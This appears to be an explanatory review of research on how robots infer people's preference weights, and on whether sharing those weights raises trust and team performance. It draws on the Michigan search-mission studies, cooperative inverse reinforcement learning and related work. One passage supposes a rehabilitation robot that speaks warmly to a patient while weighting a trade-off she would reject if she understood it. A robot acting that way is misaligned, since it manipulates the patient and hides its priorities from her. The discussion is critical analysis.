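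In the study, 25 participants answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The researchers then measured how closely the rewards the robot learned correlated with the correct ones, with 1 being a perfect match. When the robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, the median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for the two other methods, although the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. When it delivered food across a street network, the median was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38, and both differences were significant. Participants also found the questions easier to answer than those of the other methods. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) argues that this matters in its own right, because most earlier work focused on the accuracy of the result and paid little attention to the person's experience of teaching the robot.

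These correlations measure how well the robot recovered weights that the researchers had set. The researchers asked participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. The weights they treated as correct, which also counted path length, made a stretch of asphalt twice as bad as an equal stretch of grass. If a participant followed the instructions but minded grass more than those weights implied, the robot's score would have been lower even if it had learned that participant's preference perfectly.

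### Mistakes, false beliefs and unusual preferences

Tung and colleagues found a few outliers in the coffee task and suggest that these participants may not have followed the instructions. They could suggest this because they knew what the participants were supposed to prefer. A robot learning a person's own trade-off has no such standard, so it can't tell from a surprising choice alone whether the person made a mistake, believed something false, or wanted something unusual.

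Suppose the drone reports a 10 per cent threat, the adviser recommends going straight in, and the soldier deploys the armoured robot. If his health weight is about 0.9, the robot should become more cautious. If his weight is 0.7 and he pressed the wrong key, it should change nothing. If his weight is 0.7 but he thinks the drone misses gunmen and the real chance is nearer 40 per cent, it should explain how reliable the drone is.

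The response model allows for the second case only slightly. With κ at 1 and the simulation's costs, a soldier who decides for himself at a 10 per cent threat has about a 9 per cent chance of deploying if his weight is 0.7, and about a 48 per cent chance if it is 0.9. If the robot initially considered the two weights equally likely, a single deployment made by pressing the wrong key would raise the probability it assigns to 0.9 to about 84 per cent.

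Random mistakes average out, but much more slowly when the soldier is following the robot's advice. If he then went straight into three similar buildings without advice, the robot's belief would return to even. If he did so on the robot's advice, at a trust of 0.9, it would take about 42 buildings, and the whole mission has only 40. (These figures, too, are calculated from the formulas.) The correction is slow because the model gives full weight to a mistake made against the robot's advice but discounts nearly all the later behaviour that would correct it.

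False beliefs are harder to deal with because they don't average out. A soldier with a weight of 0.7 who thinks the chance is 40 per cent deploys with a probability of about 45 per cent, almost the same as a soldier with a weight of 0.9 who believes the drone. If the first soldier keeps distrusting the drone, his further choices will make the robot more confident in the wrong weight. Varying the threat level does little to distinguish a false belief from a different weight. A soldier who adds 30 percentage points to every report still deploys above some threshold, and there is always a weight at which a soldier who believes the reports has the same threshold.

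Such errors are easy to make in the search task because the robot has an earlier threat estimate that the soldier lacks. If the robot calculated q from its own combined estimate, it could mistake a sensible response to the drone's report for extreme caution. To interpret the soldier's choice correctly, it has to use the probability he had in mind, which it can only guess.

A person's attitude to risk can cause a similar confusion, since a soldier who hates uncertainty deploys as often as one who values his health more. One study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) treated risk attitude as something the robot should model separately. The researchers trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones, then paired each with partners of both kinds. In simulation, the robot's actions surprised its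 partner more when the robot was wrong about the partner's risk attitude, which shows that such errors matter. However, the robots did not have to infer from a partner's choices whether the partner disliked risk or cared about a particular goal.

A preference that depends on the situation can look like an error. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people described in their own words how close a robot's hand could come to a stove. Several wanted it to keep further away the hotter the stove was, while one wanted it to stay well clear whenever the stove was on. Another participant wanted a safety zone around people that grew with the sharpness of the object the robot was carrying. If these people kept the robot's hand away from a hot stove one day and let it near a cold one the next, a robot that learned a single fixed weight for distance would treat the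 difference as human error.

The robot can avoid some of these confusions by asking about guaranteed outcomes. "Would you rather lose 5 points of health or wait 40 seconds?" contains no probabilities, so neither distrust of the drone nor dislike of gambles can affect the answer. Repeating the question in a slightly different form would catch many mistaken answers. But the trade-off people state when calm may differ from the one they make under time pressure, which leaves the robot with two weights and no formula for deciding which is the person's own. The robot has a better chance of learning the right weight if the person knows it is learning and chooses in ways that teach it, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

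## Knowing what the other prefers

A robot may learn a person's weights without the person knowing. Even if the person does know, the robot may not register that they do. These gaps affect whether the person accepts the robot's advice, what they try to teach it, and how it interprets their choices.

Suppose the robot has learned that the soldier gives health a weight of 0.8 and uses that weight in its advice, but it also has evidence he can't see that a building is safe. If it advises going straight in when he would deploy the armoured robot, he may conclude that it gives his health too little weight, even though it is using his own weights.

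The person can also wrongly believe that the robot shares his preference. If the robot uses a weight of 0.6 and the first ten buildings all have threats of 10 or 80 per cent, it gives exactly the advice he wants. Perceived alignment will then be high until the team reaches a building with a threat of 40 per cent, where the robot's advice differs from what he wants.

Now suppose the robot uses 0.8 and the soldier rightly believes that it does. The robot still expects him to have doubts, so it stops at every door to justify its advice. If each justification takes 10 seconds, doing this at 40 buildings takes nearly seven minutes of a 25-minute mission. To avoid this delay, the robot needs to know what the soldier believes about it as well as what he prefers.

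### A game that rewards teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would aim to get coffee for itself in the morning. Engineers can prevent this by permanently giving the robot the goal of getting the person what they want. Second, the method assumes the person acts as though no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

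Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the human's reward function determines both players' reward but only the human knows it. Both players know at the start how likely each possible function is, and at each step they act and see each other's actions. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward when the robot understands what the human wants. The robot may therefore benefit from asking.

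One of their examples uses the same kind of weighted sum as the search task. A woman wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to do what is best for her at that moment would infer only that θ is below 0.5. With an average estimate of 0.25, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own work, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever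 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

A soldier can teach in the same way. Suppose the Michigan robot starts with a uniform prior and advises going straight into a building with a 24 per cent threat. With a health weight of 0.8, the soldier expects to lose 1.92 by going in and 2 by deploying, so he should just about take the advice. But if he does, at a trust of 0.5, the robot's estimate of his weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. If he deploys, it rises to about 0.86, much closer to the truth. The lesson costs him the equivalent of 0.6 seconds. (These figures come from applying the Michigan formulas with κ at 1.)

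Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in simulation, with a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot took over. A person who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A person who taught visited the other rewarding area too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated rewards more accurately and behaved better after teaching demonstrations. These worked best when the robot expected the person to make some mistakes. If it expected purely random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

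The theory simplifies the problem because the robot doesn't need to remember everything the person has done. Its current probabilities for her reward function are enough for it to choose well. But the best solution requires the person and the robot to agree perfectly, before the game begins, on how she will act and how the robot will interpret her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

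### Reading a choice as a lesson

Without that agreement, each player has to guess what the other is thinking. The robot forms a belief about what the person wants. To teach the robot, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief. To interpret what she teaches, the robot needs a belief about her belief, and so on without end.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop this regress by borrowing from research on how people teach each other. They look for a pair of strategies in which the person chooses well given how the robot will interpret her choice, and the robot interprets it correctly given how she chooses. They call such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic. The person may still make mistakes, as in the Michigan model. She wants the task to go well, and teaches the robot only as far as that will help.

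In their example, a person wants to make soup with a robot that thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from this to ever work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup. The person takes the same actions in both cases, and the robots differ only in how they interpret them.

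Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the team would make the right meal when there were four possible recipes. In the ordinary method, the person ignores what the robot is learning, and the robot expects this. The simulated person's consistency depends on a rationality coefficient, the same kind of number as κ in the Michigan model.

| Rationality coefficient | Ordinary method | Teaching person, pragmatic robot |
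|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the person chooses almost at random, because the robot can't tell a lesson from a mistake. The larger gains are possible when the person teaches exactly as the robot expects. The people were simulated and followed the robot's own model of them, so the figures don't measure how often real cooks would succeed. The robot also had to identify a recipe, not how much of one goal the cook would give up for another.

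A person and a robot can also cooperate under different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button to ask for a red one. The two would cooperate just as well if the colors were swapped, provided both knew it. People tend to choose the obvious convention, but a robot can't derive it from the rewards alone.

It is risky for the robot to assume that the person is teaching. If the cook waited because her phone rang, the pragmatic robot would take the pause as a request for soup. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two possible mismatches. It proves that, in any game where both players receive the same reward, a literal robot, which takes choices at face value, does better with a person who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who doesn't teach.

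The result follows if each player responds as well as possible to the partner they expect. Suppose a literal robot works with a person who doesn't teach. If the person starts teaching, the team can't do worse, because she changes her behaviour only when that raises their shared reward. If instead the robot starts expecting her to teach and she doesn't, the team can't do better, because the literal robot was already the best partner for her. A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach therefore has a reason to build the literal robot. The Michigan robot is literal, since its formulas don't account for a soldier who deploys in order to correct its estimate.

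### When the robot's belief is hidden

To choose the right lesson, the cook has to know that the robot expects salad. Fisac and colleagues assumed that she could work out the robot's belief from its behaviour, and treated any errors as noise in her choices. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption unrealistic. In their model, the person must estimate the robot's belief and may get it wrong.

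The simulated person keeps 100 guesses about what the robot currently believes. After each round, she updates every guess as the robot would have updated its belief, then compares the guesses with the robot's next action. If the robot reaches for spinach, the guesses in which it expects salad become more likely. The procedure, called particle filtering, copies those guesses and drops the ones that explain the action badly. The person then chooses what to teach according to her latest estimate.

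Li and colleagues compared this method with three others on a cooking task and a task in which the two players move around a grid to collect rewards. They ran each experiment ten times with simulated people who made some mistakes. In the cooking task, the new method gave the robot the most confidence in the person's true preference, and it earned the highest average reward in the larger versions, with eight or ten recipes. In the grid task, it also came closest to the true preference, although its estimates fluctuated much more. The method that assumed a perfectly rational person did poorly in both tasks because it led the robot to misread the person's mistakes.

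A further experiment shows that the person can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what she prefers. Li and colleagues varied the rationality coefficient and ran 500 rounds of the cooking task. At 0.5, the person acted so randomly that neither side's beliefs settled. At 1, 5 and 10, her estimate of the robot's belief became about equally accurate, after roughly 260, 140 and 80 rounds. But the robot became less confident in her true preference at 10 than at 5. The researchers suggest that a highly rational person is worse at producing actions that teach the robot. Whatever the reason, knowing what the robot believes helps a person only if her actions show it what she wants.

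The model relaxes only part of the original assumption. The simulated person can't see the robot's belief, but she knows how the robot learns and chooses, and she uses both to update 100 guesses about that belief every round. The robot interprets her actions as if her estimate of its belief were already correct. A real soldier would know much less about the robot and would have 40 buildings, rather than 260 rounds, in which to estimate what it believes about him.

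### Misstating a goal because of a false belief

People who wrongly predict how a robot will behave may also misreport their preferences to it. Suppose the soldier knows that his health weight is 0.8 but wrongly thinks the robot is reckless, so he reports 0.9 to compensate. If the robot uses the reported weight, it will recommend deploying above 11 per cent instead of 25, and he will find it too cautious.

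Mechergui and Sreedharan built a method for recovering a user's goal from instructions based on such a mistake. In their tea example, the user also tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the cupboard and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still learn from this plan by working out what the user expected to be true at the end, which is that there would be tea made from good leaves and that the robot would have used a ladder. The true goal must be among these outcomes, but the user may not care about all of them.

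The robot asks about particular facts, such as whether it matters that it uses the ladder. A general question like "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't reveal the rest of what the user wants, because people leave out things they can't imagine happening differently, such as tea containing water. It first asks the questions whose answers should tell it most about whether it can achieve the goal. It stops when it has a plan that satisfies everything the user might still want, or when it learns that the goal is impossible. In the tea example, it needed an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, and never more than eight.

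The researchers also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, with a program answering the robot's questions. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything the user expected and didn't need to ask anything. The method saved few questions in block-stacking problems. In one case, the robot asked an average of 7.3 out of a possible 8.

The method works only because the robot knows what the user believes about it, including that it can climb. Mechergui and Sreedharan take this knowledge as given, but a robot in a kitchen would have to acquire it. The robot also couldn't learn how the user weighs conflicting goals by asking yes-or-no questions about facts. The user may want both good leaves and tea soon, and the robot would still have to ask how long the good leaves were worth waiting for.

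### Showing people the robot's reward function

The robot can show the person what it believes so that they don't have to guess. Sanneman and Shah argue that people may find it too hard to keep track of a robot's changing belief, and that they could teach the robot more efficiently if they saw where its estimate was wrong. Sanneman and Shah divide explanations, like their measures, into those about weights and those about behaviour.

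An adviser that weighted health at 0.6 and time at 0.4 could display both numbers. If it had dozens of goals, it could show only the most important ones or combine several into a broader one, such as "comfort". But a soldier who knows the weights may still fail to predict the advice.

The robot could instead demonstrate its best and worst plans, or show what it would recommend in the situations where a mistake would lead to the greatest loss. It could also break down the expected loss by goal. At a 40 per cent threat, the adviser would show a loss of 2.4 from going straight in, all from injury, and a loss of 4 from deploying, all from time. A soldier could then see that the adviser was giving too much weight to the delay.

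Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of weights to work better in simple tasks and descriptions of behaviour to work better in complex ones. They also expected people to understand the reward function less well, with either kind of description, while doing another task. The soldier is in that position, with limited time and gunmen to worry about.

### One commander and three scouts

Yuan and colleagues tested explanations with people who were teaching robots as they worked. Each participant played the commander in the scouting game and guided three robot scouts from one corner of a 20-by-20-tile map to the opposite corner. Each commander received one of seven sets of weights for the four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The scouts weren't given the weights and always started with an estimate of 25 per cent for each goal.

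In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the scout made a new plan from the updated weights and carried it out without asking again, so the commander couldn't steer the scouts by rejecting one route after another. Each scout proposed the route that was best under the current estimate of the weights, so a commander who saw three routes that ignored the bombs could tell that the estimate was wrong. Yuan and colleagues chose this over proposing routes for the information the answers would provide. They reasoned that the most informative proposals are often those the robot is least sure about, which would make it look unreliable.

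The scouts interpreted each response in two ways. They took an accepted route as evidence for weights that favoured it, and a rejected route as evidence against weights that favoured it. They also assumed that the commander was teaching. Three proposals allowed eight combinations of accepting and rejecting, and the scouts inferred which true weights would have led the commander to pick that combination over the other seven. This is Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic reading, but with real people giving the feedback.

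The commanders saw one of three kinds of message:

- One group saw only the proposed routes.
- A second group also saw a brief explanation of the main benefit, for example that a route was among the fastest.
- A third group saw the brief explanation and a full one, which included the costs, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

The scouts learned and planned the same way for all three groups, so the experiment tested the explanations. It doesn't show how much the scouts gained by assuming that commanders were teaching.

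Of the 167 students who completed the introduction and passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and 13 as statistical outliers, leaving 135, or 45 per group. They identified the outliers by their alignment scores, which the study was measuring, so the groups may look more consistent than they were.

The researchers measured how well the scouts had learned by comparing the scouts' estimated order of the goals' importance with the true order. They used Kendall's rank correlation, the same kind of measure as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which gives unrelated orders a score of around 0. By the end of the game, the scouts scored about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, 0.5 means that they had three out of four pairs of goals in the right order. Both explanation groups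 did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. The two explanation groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The scouts followed the same procedure in every group, so they must have learned more because the commanders gave them better feedback. But the scores measure only the order of the weights. Scouts that estimated weights of 40 per cent for time and 20 per cent for each other goal would score the same as scouts that estimated 70 and 10, although the second team would give up far more exploration to save a minute.

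Every second round, the commanders used sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. Commanders who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning. From halfway through the game, commanders who saw full explanations were more accurate than those in either other condition. Brief explanations had a significant advantage over proposals alone only at the end.

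Brief explanations therefore helped people guide the robots about as well as full ones did, but gave them a poorer understanding of what the robots had learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting was too crude to convey what they had understood. Games with full explanations also took longer, averaging 32 minutes compared with about 22 for brief ones, although the number of rounds was almost the same.

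The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts, measured by their confidence in them and their fear that the scouts would cause harm. The researchers point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so the commanders may have had little reason to distrust them, whatever they were told.

### Seeming to share a preference

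The sliders measured how accurately commanders understood the scouts, which isn't the same as perceived alignment. Suppose a commander's assigned weight on time is 70 per cent and the scouts' estimate is 40. If the commander thinks the scouts are using 70, he wrongly perceives perfect alignment. If a full explanation reveals the actual estimate, his understanding improves but his perceived alignment falls. An honest explanation should raise perceived alignment only when the robot's priorities are closer to the person's than the person thought.

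A robot can also seem to understand people's values without learning anything about the person in front of it. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would be more likely to follow such a robot. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are talking heads with projected faces, while the robots described pictures. One robot connected the pictures to human experience, for example by remarking how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, and the other commented only on things like the colours. When the researchers later explained what they meant by value awareness, 82 per cent of the participants correctly identified the more value-aware robot.

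In the main task, participants chose which of two words better fitted each of 21 sets of images. The researchers had chosen sets for which a separate group of 60 people found both words about equally suitable. After each choice, the robots announced their answers, and the participant could then change their own.

Participants changed their answer 2.8 per cent of the time when only the value-aware robot disagreed with them, and 1.0 per cent of the time when only the other robot did. This difference was not significant, so the robot that seemed aware of values had no measurable advantage in persuading people. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed 22.7 per cent of their answers and took longer to decide.

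Participants rated the value-aware robot higher on loyalty, at 4.3 against 3.8 on a six-point scale, and on purity, which the questionnaire links to self-discipline. They also looked at it more than at the other robot while it described a picture, though Pusceddu and colleagues treat this result as tentative. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on people's choices. The robots also followed a fixed script, so their answers didn't show how well they understood the participant. Choosing a word for a picture also didn't require anyone to give up one goal for another.

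The loyalty ratings still matter for a robot that advises on such trade-offs, because a few scripted remarks produced them. A rehabilitation robot could talk warmly about a patient's pain while weighting the trade-off so that it assigns her exercises she would refuse if she understood the calculation. She may not think to check. Pusceddu and colleagues cite earlier focus groups in which people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so didn't worry about it.

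## What a shared preference does for trust and performance

Testing whether people trust a robot more when it weighs their goals as they do is hard, because the researcher has to vary the robot's weights and keep everything else the same. Bhat and colleagues first did this in a computer simulation, where they could set how much weight a simulated soldier and robot each gave to health. They then tested robots with students.

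### Trust as a running count

The simulated soldier's trust depends on a running count of the robot's successes (good advice) and failures (bad advice). His average trust is α/(α + β), where α rises with each success and β with each failure. As an invented example, suppose he starts with α = 6 and β = 4, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. His average trust starts at 0.6. One success would raise it to 0.64, and one failure would lower it to 0.5. After 20 successes it would be 0.87, and a failure would then lower it only to 0.81. The researchers took the values they used from people in an earlier experiment. The soldier's trust at any moment is a random draw from a beta distribution with his current average.

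After the search, when the soldier knows whether there was a gunman, he judges the advice by his own weights. An injury and a deployment carry equal penalties in the simulation, so all that matters about his weights is whether the one for health is above or below 0.5. If it is above 0.5, he approves of deploying where there was a gunman and of going straight in where there was none. If it is below 0.5, he always approves of going straight in.

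### When the town is dangerous

Bhat and colleagues varied both health weights and looked at the soldier's trust at the end of the mission. Each building had a 30 per cent chance of holding a threat in one set of runs and a 70 per cent chance in another. Trust could end very low when a cautious soldier had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs was larger in the more dangerous town, while in the safer one soldiers trusted even a badly matched robot.

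A robot with a health weight of 0.5 shows why, since it advises going straight in at every door. For a soldier with a weight of 0.7, this advice succeeds at every empty building and fails at every occupied one, so it succeeds about seven times in ten at the lower threat rate and three in ten at the higher. A soldier with a weight of 0.3 approves every time. The same pattern appeared when researchers compared this fixed robot with one that learned and adopted the soldier's weight. For soldiers below 0.5, trust in the two robots did not clearly differ. For soldiers above 0.5, trust fell in the fixed robot but not in the adapting one.

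Bhat and colleagues conclude that trust requires value alignment only when the risks are high. Their simulated soldiers are built to trust advice that suits their weights, so the simulation could hardly have shown that alignment never matters. It does show that a mismatch can go unnoticed while little goes wrong, if people judge advice in roughly this way.

### A matched pair with little trust

Contrary to the overall pattern, the soldier's trust was generally very low when the soldier and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their preferences matched almost exactly.

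If a soldier and robot both give health a weight of 0.95 and a building has a 10 per cent chance of containing a threat, going straight in has an expected loss of 0.95 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.95, while deploying has a certain loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. (These figures are calculated from the model.) The robot therefore recommends deploying, and the soldier would choose the same on his own more often than not. But on average, nine in ten such buildings are empty. The soldier sees each of those deployments as wasted and counts it as a failure, so he counts only one success in ten.

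Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot maximises expected reward while the person judges by what actually happened. The model's method of counting also contributes. If the soldier added up his losses instead of counting failures, the total would be 5 for the ten deployments, compared with 9.5 if he had gone straight in every time. The single success far outweighed the nine failures, but the model counts every success equally, whether it saves a life or a few seconds.

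Nobody has shown that real people tally outcomes this way, though the Michigan experiments encouraged it somewhat by reminding participants, on the screen where they rated their trust, whether the last building had held a gunman. Because of the cautious pair, Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between fully matching a person's weights and ignoring them.

### Three robots for each student

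For the experiments with people, the researchers built three versions of the adviser:

- The non-learner assumes that the student's weights are the same as its own. It uses these weights to plan its advice, to estimate the student's trust and to predict what the student will do.
- The non-adaptive learner infers the student's weights from the student's choices and uses them for its estimates and predictions, but it still plans with its own weights.
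- The adaptive learner infers the student's weights and also plans with them.

The non-learner and the non-adaptive learner pursue the same trade-off. Their advice can still differ, because a robot that knows the student better should predict more accurately when the student will listen.

Each student played three missions of 40 buildings, one with each robot. The order varied, and the students did not know which robot was which. After every building, the clock stopped while the student used a slider to rate their trust in the recommendations. After each mission, the student completed a longer questionnaire about trust, and answered questions about their workload and their intention to rely on the robot.

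Bhat and colleagues first reported results from 12 engineering students, with robots that started from a uniform prior. On the questionnaire, students trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the others. On the slider, they trusted it significantly more than the non-learner, but its lead over the non-adaptive learner was not significant, though it came close at the end of the mission (p = 0.057). Students also accepted more of its recommendations. The researchers mention better performance in their conclusion too, but list no measure of it.

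Bhat and Shi then reported two larger experiments. In one, 30 students worked with robots that started from the informed prior, which the team had built from earlier players of the same game. In the other, 24 worked with robots that started from the uniform prior. The table gives the averages.

| Prior | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
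| Informed | Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Informed | Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Intention to rely (seven-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Informed | Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | Trust after the last building | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
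| Uniform | Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | Intention to rely (seven-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uniform | Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, the results for the three robots were almost the same. Trust did not differ on any of the three measures, and students accepted about nine in ten recommendations from each robot. The only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner harder to predict. The difference could also be due to chance, because they tested seven measures, and seven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level produce at least one false positive about 30 per cent of the time. These measures are related,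 so the true figure is probably lower, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

With the uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the other robots on every measure, accepted more of its recommendations and intended to rely on it more. The difference in average trust was about as large as the standard deviation between students, which is a big effect. Trust in the other two robots fell during the mission and ended at about a third of the scale. Students also reported less frustration with the adaptive learner and thought they had performed better with it.

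These results are not fully independent. The companion chapter presents the second experiment again, with the same 24 students, as a test of the simulation. Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data when they published the results from 12 students, so some of those 12 may also be among the 24.

### More trust, similar scores

Team performance, the weighted percentage of health and time left, did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. The adaptive learner had the lowest average in the experiment with the informed prior and the highest in the one with the uniform prior. The University of Michigan nevertheless announced that the study was the first to demonstrate that "trust and team performance improve" when a robot adapts. In the same announcement, Bhat more accurately listed the benefits as trust, reliance, lower workload and higher perceived performance.

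Bhat and Shi write that adapting built trust while maintaining performance, but their data do not establish that performance stayed the same. In the second experiment, the adaptive learner's average score was almost 6 points higher than the non-learner's. The standard deviation between students was 14 to 19 points, so an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real 6-point difference.

If there was no difference, it was probably because students did not need the robot. Bhat and colleagues point out that the drone's report usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves, so they chose much the same actions whichever robot advised them. The adaptive learner predicted those actions more accurately but did not improve them. Because the drone was usually right, the robot's earlier threat estimate evidently added little.

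Trust could improve performance more if the robot knew something important that the person could not see. A soldier who had stopped listening to the non-learning robot would then miss real warnings. The Michigan experiments did not test this. Trust can also rise for the wrong reasons. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated teams with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the worst performance, while teams recovering from a loss of trust were the most productive and had the lowest trust. The simulation had no human participants, but it illustrates why trust cannot be used as a measure of performance.

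A mismatch does seem to lower performance when the robot itself acts in the task. In the risk-attitude study from *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, teams with both real and simulated partners earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when the robot was wrong about its partner's attitude to risk. The robot had a false belief about its partner, which is not quite the same as having a different preference. Still, a person has less chance to correct a robot that acts than one that only advises.

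### What the students were trusting

In the second experiment, students trusted the adaptive learner more than two alternatives. Whether they did so because it shared their preference depends partly on what those alternatives were like.

Bhat and Shi do not give the fixed weights of the comparison robots. In the study with 12 students, the team set them from the uniform prior, and in the simulation the fixed robot used the mean of that prior, 0.5. If the second experiment also used 0.5 and the simulation's scale for losses, the comparison robots' weights would have favoured going straight in at every building, even one where the drone reported a 90 per cent threat. Students accepted about 28 of these robots' 40 recommendations although only 17 buildings were empty, so either students took considerable risks or the advice was less one-sided. In any case, the earlier players had mostly favoured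 health over time, and a robot that weights the two equally gives such people reckless advice, so the experiment may have compared one sensible robot with two reckless ones.

The fixed weights in the first experiment presumably came from the informed prior, because Bhat and Shi attribute the lack of differences to the robots already being close to the students' preferences. The robots with fixed weights never adopted any student's personal weights, yet average trust in them was above 0.7, compared with 0.65 for the adaptive learner that started from the uniform prior. The two groups contained different students, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that a robot's weights need to be near the person's, but it doesn't suggest that they have to be tailored to that person when a good average is available.

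It also suggests that having to learn a person's preference during the mission lowers trust. The adaptive learner with the uniform prior also starts at 0.5 and moves from there only after some refusals. The trust model keeps counting the learner's early failures for the rest of the mission. Students' trust in this learner was 0.64 after the last building, compared with between 0.76 and 0.81 in the other experiment.

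Agreement is a rival explanation, since students may like an adviser that recommends what they were going to do anyway, whatever its reasons. Bhat and colleagues think the larger number of agreements led to the higher trust and lower workload. Across both experiments, trust was high wherever students accepted about 36 recommendations and low wherever they accepted about 28. This pattern doesn't establish that agreement caused the trust, because people who trust a robot also accept more of its advice.

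The adaptive learner may also have looked more accurate. Gunmen were in 23 of the 40 buildings, and students saw the outcome each time. A robot that always advised going straight in would have been wrong 23 times for anyone who cared more about an injury than a deployment. A student who didn't care about the robot's priorities could have concluded that it was bad at spotting danger.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding three robots. One could have fixed weights that were too cautious, so that it differed from the student without being reckless. Another could use weights learned from a different student. A third could copy the student's usual choices without representing any trade-off, then be tested in a new kind of building where it could not rely on those choices. If students trusted the copying robot just as much, agreement would be enough to explain the result.

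### Similar rankings and similar values

Research on other machines avoids some of these problems because participants learn about the machine's priorities directly. The closest parallel to the Michigan work is *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, a study by Verberne, Ham and Midden of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed for the driver. The researchers asked 61 people to rank comfort, fuel saving and speed by importance. Half then read about systems with the same ranking, and half about systems with the reverse ranking. Every system had the same three goals, so what the researchers called "goal sharing" was a shared preference between those goals.

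People rated the trustworthiness of the matching systems at 4.40 on a seven-point scale and the reversed ones at 3.95, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction. They also found the matching systems clearly more acceptable, at 0.58 compared with −0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. An earlier study by the same team had included safety among the goals, so people might have distrusted the mismatched systems because they seemed unsafe. Removing safety from the goals dealt with that objection, which is similar to the objection to using a reckless robot for comparison.

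Nobody in the study drove a car or received advice, so agreement about actions can't explain the difference. But participants had little information beyond a description that included two rankings. The system's role in driving affected trust more than the match did. Systems that only gave information scored 4.78, and those that took over accelerating and braking without informing the driver scored 3.65.

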